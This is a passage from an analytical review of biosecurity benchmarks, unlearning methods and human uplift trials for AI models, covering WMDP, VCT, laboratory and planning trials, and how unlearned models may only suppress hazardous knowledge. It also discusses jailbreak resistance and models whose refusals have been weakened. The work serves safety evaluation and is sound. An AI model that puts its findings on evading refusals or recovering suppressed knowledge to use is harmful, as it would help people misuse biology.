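Few unlearning studies seem to report scores on VCT, HPCT or World-Class Biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, lists WMDP, VCT and ABC-Bench together but mentions removing knowledge only in connection with WMDP. Marshall and colleagues also describe WMDP biology as a target for unlearning, but none of the newer knowledge tests.

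Anyone can download WMDP, whereas SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes HPCT, MBCT and World-Class Biology as non-public. Keeping these tests private makes the answers less likely to leak into training data, but it also makes it harder for academic groups to reproduce other people's results.

Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, the usual choices in unlearning studies, would also probably score too low on VCT for a drop to be clear. They are smaller and older than Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and scored only 23.8%. If a model scored 10% before unlearning, a fall to the few per cent expected from guessing would be hard to detect with about 100 questions.

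A stronger open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-120b, would make the experiment possible. It scores 40.7% on VCT and 86.3% on WMDP biology, so researchers could apply an unlearning method and see whether both scores fell. If only the WMDP score fell, the method would have left the model's practical virology knowledge largely intact. If both fell, researchers would still have to read the VCT replies, because VCT counts refusals and unreadable output as wrong answers.

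## Do benchmark scores track real misuse capability?

Benchmark scores predict fairly well how a model will do on similar questions, but they predict much less well how much it will help a beginner in a laboratory. A lower WMDP score means less risk of misuse only if the proxy knowledge it tests correlates with hazardous knowledge, the model gives users that hazardous knowledge in a form they can use, and this help makes them more likely to succeed.

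A benchmark score can be weakly correlated with a user's success even when each stage linking them is fairly strongly correlated with the next. If each stage depends only on the one before it, the overall correlation is roughly the product of the correlations between stages. Three correlations of 0.8 would give an overall correlation of only about 0.5 (0.8³).

### Public and private questions

The most direct evidence that WMDP's proxy questions track more hazardous knowledge comes from 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues kept private. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B did about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with CUT. CUT used neither set for training, so its effect extended to questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish.

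The comparison is small, though. Zephyr-7B got about 65% of the public questions right before unlearning. At that level, the standard error for 122 questions is

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 122)

or 4.3 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 9 points between the public and private scores could be chance. Two models are also too few to show whether models that do better on the public questions generally do better on the private ones.

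The public and private question sets also share features unrelated to hazard. They came from the same project and threat models, and every question has four options. If the writers tended to make the right answer the longest, the private questions probably have that flaw too, and some of the agreement between the sets comes from models guessing the longest option. Agreement after unlearning is even less surprising, because a method that disrupts everything a model does with virology will lower its score on any virology test. RMU also lowered scores on harmless boundary questions.

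Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that a shared format can make two benchmarks rank models more similarly than a shared subject does. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or nearly identical results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Using the same scoring format had about twice the estimated effect on two benchmarks' agreement as measuring the same concept (0.28 against 0.14). One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

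Li and colleagues showed that two models answered fewer sensitive multiple-choice questions correctly after unlearning. They overstate this result when they say it demonstrates that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. A stronger check would have different experts write the sensitive questions, require the models to write out their answers, and test many more models.

### How closely WMDP follows general ability

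Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. Several of them had also worked on WMDP. They took 26 chat models and combined each one's results on 12 general tests into a single capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models (70.8% of it). They then calculated

capabilities correlation = rank correlation between capability scores and safety scores

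and did the same with the amount of computing used in training. They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Test | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, reversed | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP chemistry, reversed | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity, reversed | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.7% | 77.2% |
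| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Resistance to two automated jailbreaks | −42.8% and −28.4% | −22.5% and −9.2% |

Ordinary chat models rank in nearly the same order on WMDP as they would on a general test. In biology, the rank correlation is 0.875, so general ability accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in rank. With 26 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.73 and 0.95, and the uncertainty is larger if some of the models are closely related.

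Ren and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that more capable models are more likely to have knowledge that people could misuse. That is plausible, since a model that knows more about everything will usually know more virology. But we would see the same correlation if WMDP scores depended mainly on careful reading and good guessing, which also improve with general ability.

The correlation between WMDP and MMLU scores makes WMDP less useful for comparing two ordinary models, because MMLU would usually rank them the same way. The correlation is a much smaller problem for unlearning studies, which test the same model before and after unlearning. If a model's WMDP score falls by 30 points and its MMLU score by one point, a change in general ability can't explain the result.

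Small collections of models can produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, compared models' MMLU scores with how often they correctly judged harmless records of agent behaviour to be harmless. The correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but only 0.16 across 20. On the same test, a measure that also counted unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, so the choice of score also matters.

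Willingness to help with harmful requests depends much less on general ability. The jailbreak results in the table suggest this. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take unsafe actions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. So a knowledge score can't be used to measure willingness.

A model's willingness to answer harmful requests may not be a single quantity either. Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often agreed poorly with one another. They caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the tests are badly made, since models may refuse some kinds of request more readily than others. Comparing models' harmful-request scores from different benchmarks is therefore a poor way to judge which is safer.

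Truthfulness scores have become more correlated with general ability. Larger models tended to do worse on TruthfulQA when it first appeared, but Ren and colleagues list it among the tests on which a developer can now raise the score just by making the model more capable.

### From knowledge to usable help

A model with hazardous knowledge gives usable help only if it answers and enough of the answer is right. WMDP tests separate facts and averages the results, while a long task can fail at any step. If errors are independent, a ten-step plan will be entirely correct 35% of the time when each step has a 90% chance of being right, but only 11% of the time when each has an 80% chance. Modest differences in knowledge could therefore greatly change the chance of completing a long task, unless the user can spot mistakes and try again.

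Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, built a measure on this logic. It splits a model's instructions into steps, estimates how likely each step is to succeed and multiplies the estimates:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The method estimates each probability from the outcomes of the 20 most similar items in a collection of benchmark material.

They applied it to Dolphin, a version of the small model Llama-3-8B with weakened refusals. Dolphin scored 66.0% on WMDP biology, against 71.0% for the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and answered three fewer chemistry questions correctly. Its MMLU score was also 6.6 points lower. Dolphin still answered requests about weapons with instructions that the method rated as having some chance of success, even though its benchmark scores alone might suggest it was slightly safer than the standard model.

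Kim and Potluri conclude that weaker refusals had unlocked the model's potential for misuse. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't test it, because they scored only the instructions Dolphin wrote. The original model may have refused every request or answered some. Comparing the two models also can't isolate the effect of refusals, because the training that produced Dolphin changed its other abilities too.

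The absolute figures are also unreliable. For one type of weapon, the method's estimate of the chance of success was 1.18%, while two annotators with PhDs estimated 16.5%. For another, the figures were 0.82% and 0.5%. Similarity to benchmark questions is weak evidence that instructions would work, and Kim and Potluri recommend treating the final score as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The example still shows that making a model much more willing to help may not change its WMDP score, or may even lower it.

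### Novices answering questions with a model's help

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of tasks, including VCT and HPCT, and spent up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did a single coding task under one of these two conditions.

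Novices with models did far better, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline says they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio:

odds = chance of being right ÷ chance of being wrong

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose to about three and a half times its starting level.

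On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts with internet access but no models scored 22.2%. On HPCT, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, and the experts scored 31.0%. So models that do well on these tests can give an untrained person much of that ability, at least for answering the tests' own questions.

That condition limits what the result can show about misuse. A novice could do well by copying the model's answer, and the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The study is better evidence that people can get correct answers from a model than that they can use those answers. Also, only ten people answered most of the written questions, and all participants knew which condition they were in.

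The only test that showed no benefit from using models was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Everyone had received the main scientific paper for the task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage. If so, the stored knowledge that unlearning targets matters most to people who couldn't find the right source themselves. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

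Refusals didn't seem to hinder participants much elsewhere. Of those with models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement, since someone could have had trouble without mentioning it, but it suggests that a model's refusal score may be a poor measure of how much a patient user can get from it.

### The laboratory trial

The largest public test of physical laboratory work had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease.

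In the trial, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so they had fewer safeguards than usual. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could retry each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

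Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differed by one participant on the main measure. The ratio of their success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that models more than doubled the chance of completing the sequence or greatly reduced it.

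Results on the individual tasks suggest some benefit from using models. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. That difference was significant among participants who attended regularly, but this comparison is less reliable because it leaves out everyone who dropped out. Participants with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

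The researchers also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it does make a very large benefit from these language models look unlikely.

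The trial had too little statistical power because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore does not prove that models don't help.

Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their high scores on VCT and similar tests, so the trial shows that high scores don't guarantee a large effect in the laboratory. Some of the shortfall came from the models, which often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA, but the users may have contributed too, since novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Videos can show how to handle equipment in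 a way that text can't, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably don't explain why uplift was so much larger on the computer tasks. Models seem to help novices much more with answering questions correctly than with laboratory work. But the studies differ in many other ways, and the Hong trial's upper estimate for a typical task is not far below the threefold gain on the computer tasks.

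The trial's results could overstate or understate real misuse capability. Participants did not have to get materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial treated the tasks separately, which made the work easier than it would be in practice. But participants had only four hours of training in using models, and a more determined group might have got more help from them. The models are also well over a year old, and much more capable ones have come out since.

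### Beam's planning trial

The trial in Reflection AI's report on Beam compares two models that score almost the same on HPCT, a knowledge test. Beam got 61% and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, got 60%. Twenty people without scientific training, ten using each model, each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert checked each plan against 14 requirements. Meeting the requirements counted for 80% of a plan's score, and how far it got through the stages in order counted for the other 20%.

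The two models had equal knowledge, but users scored an average of 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. The difference wasn't statistically significant. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and without that person the group's average would be about 1.1. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

Even if the gap is real, it may not come from a difference in the models' knowledge. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests in BioTIER, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%, so Beam may also have refused to help participants more often. The skill of the one participant who succeeded may also explain part of the gap.

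Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons. The trial had no group without a model, so it didn't measure uplift directly. The 17 scores of zero partly support the conclusion, because people without a model could hardly have done worse. But the trial can't show whether the person who scored 56 would have done as well without Kimi K3, and exceptional users matter more than typical ones when the concern is rare, catastrophic misuse.

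The results are still evidence that HPCT scores are a poor measure of how much a model helps novices. Both models scored about twice as high as the human expert reference on it, yet most people who used them couldn't produce a plan that met even one requirement. HPCT gives the model a precise question with statements to judge, while these participants had to work out what to ask.

Anthropic reported more uplift in earlier planning trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, its tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on plans for acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. These results and Beam's trial leave the evidence on planning mixed, and a few participants could change the result of any one study.

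### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a model's knowledge can lead to harm more directly because an agent can carry out an attack without a person's help. It can also run its code, see the error and try again within seconds, whereas a failed laboratory step can set work back by days. One missing fact is therefore less likely to stop the agent, and persistence and skill at fixing errors, which four-option questions don't measure, should matter more.

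The question scores mostly follow general ability, and there is little evidence on whether they also predict success at hands-on tasks. In Meta's comparison of four models, described earlier, the model that scored highest on the questions did worst on the practice challenges, and the model that scored lowest did best. If the two rankings were unrelated, that reversal would happen about one time in twelve, so it is too weak to show that higher question scores predict worse hands-on performance.

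Human uplift trials are a less complete measure of risk here, since a model that can complete an attack alone doesn't need a skilled user. In an early example from Meta, *CyberSecEval 3* by Shengye Wan and colleagues (2024), 62 employees attempted hacking exercises first without a language model and then with Llama 3 405B. The model made no statistically significant difference. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because current agents can do much more than Llama 3 could.

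The natural way to test unlearning is to give an agent the same practice challenges before and after the model is unlearned. Its success rate might fall because RMU made the model worse at reading code, even if the model kept its knowledge of particular attacks. If the agent could find the missing facts in documentation, its success rate might hardly change despite a much lower WMDP score. The model would need to solve many of the challenges before unlearning, or a fall would be hard to detect.

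### Is a low score more informative than a high one?

Li and colleagues trust a low WMDP score more than a high one. The laboratory and planning trials support their caution about high scores, since models that outscored experts on knowledge tests gave novices little measurable help with longer tasks.

There is less direct evidence about whether low scores indicate low misuse capability, because the trials used models that score well. The strongest support is that scores correlate with general ability. An ordinary model that does badly on WMDP usually does badly at most other things, so it is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult project.

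That reasoning doesn't apply to unlearned models. After RMU, Zephyr-7B had a low WMDP score but a nearly unchanged MMLU score, a combination we would not expect from an ordinary model. We can't use the pattern among ordinary models to estimate how much help such a model could give, especially if someone restores its suppressed knowledge.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes the meaning of a low score. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a model has the knowledge, and let s be the chance that a model with the knowledge would still score low. If a model without the knowledge always scores low, then after a low score

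chance that the knowledge is there = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + 1 − p)

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 50% chance that a model has the dangerous knowledge, and that a model without it always scores low. An ordinary model with the knowledge might score low only 1% of the time, so a low score would reduce the chance that the knowledge is there to about 1%. After an unlearning method that often suppresses knowledge without removing it, a model that still has the knowledge might score low 80% of the time, so a low score would leave a 44% chance that the knowledge is there. These inputs are invented, but recovery tests have shown that, after some unlearning methods, models that still have the knowledge can often score low.

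A high score is more informative than a low one for judging whether unlearning worked. A model that still gets 65% of the biology questions right has almost certainly kept much of the knowledge, because guessing from the answer options gets only about half right.

### Measuring uplift from an unlearned model

None of the trials described here included an unlearned model, so they can't show whether a lower WMDP score after unlearning makes a model less helpful to a would-be attacker. A trial that tested this would need three groups: people without a model, people with the original model and people with the unlearned one. The result could then be

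share of uplift removed = (success with original − success with unlearned) ÷ (success with original − success without a model)

If 20% of people succeeded without a model, 40% with the original and 25% with the unlearned version, unlearning would have removed 75% of the uplift.

A laboratory trial of this kind would have to be very large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

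7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. In the Hong trial's cell culture task, the rates were 68.8% with models and 55.3% without. Even if unlearning removed the whole of that benefit, the trial would need about 200 people per group, or 600 altogether, roughly four times as many as took part. If unlearning removed only half of it, the number would be several times higher again.

Testing people on computer tasks would cost much less. About 100 independent answers per group would be enough to detect a difference like the one in the Zhang study, where accuracy was 17% in one group and 5% in the other. In practice, the study would need more, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The same participants could also do harmless biology tasks, which would show how much useful help the unlearning had removed.

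The original model would have to provide uplift, so researchers would again need a stronger open-weight model than Zephyr-7B. They would also have to stop both the original and unlearned versions from refusing, because a difference in how often they refuse could be mistaken for a difference in knowledge.

Marshall and colleagues point out that uplift studies are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so they can't replace tests of the models themselves. Benchmarks and recovery tests could rule out the unlearning methods that clearly fail, leaving one or two for a trial with people.

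Such a trial should also record what participants do with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false information may hinder a misuser more than a refusal, because a person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They didn't test this by giving some participants refusals and others false answers. A trial with unlearned models could make that comparison, since some unlearning methods leave a model inventing answers and others can train it to say it doesn't know.
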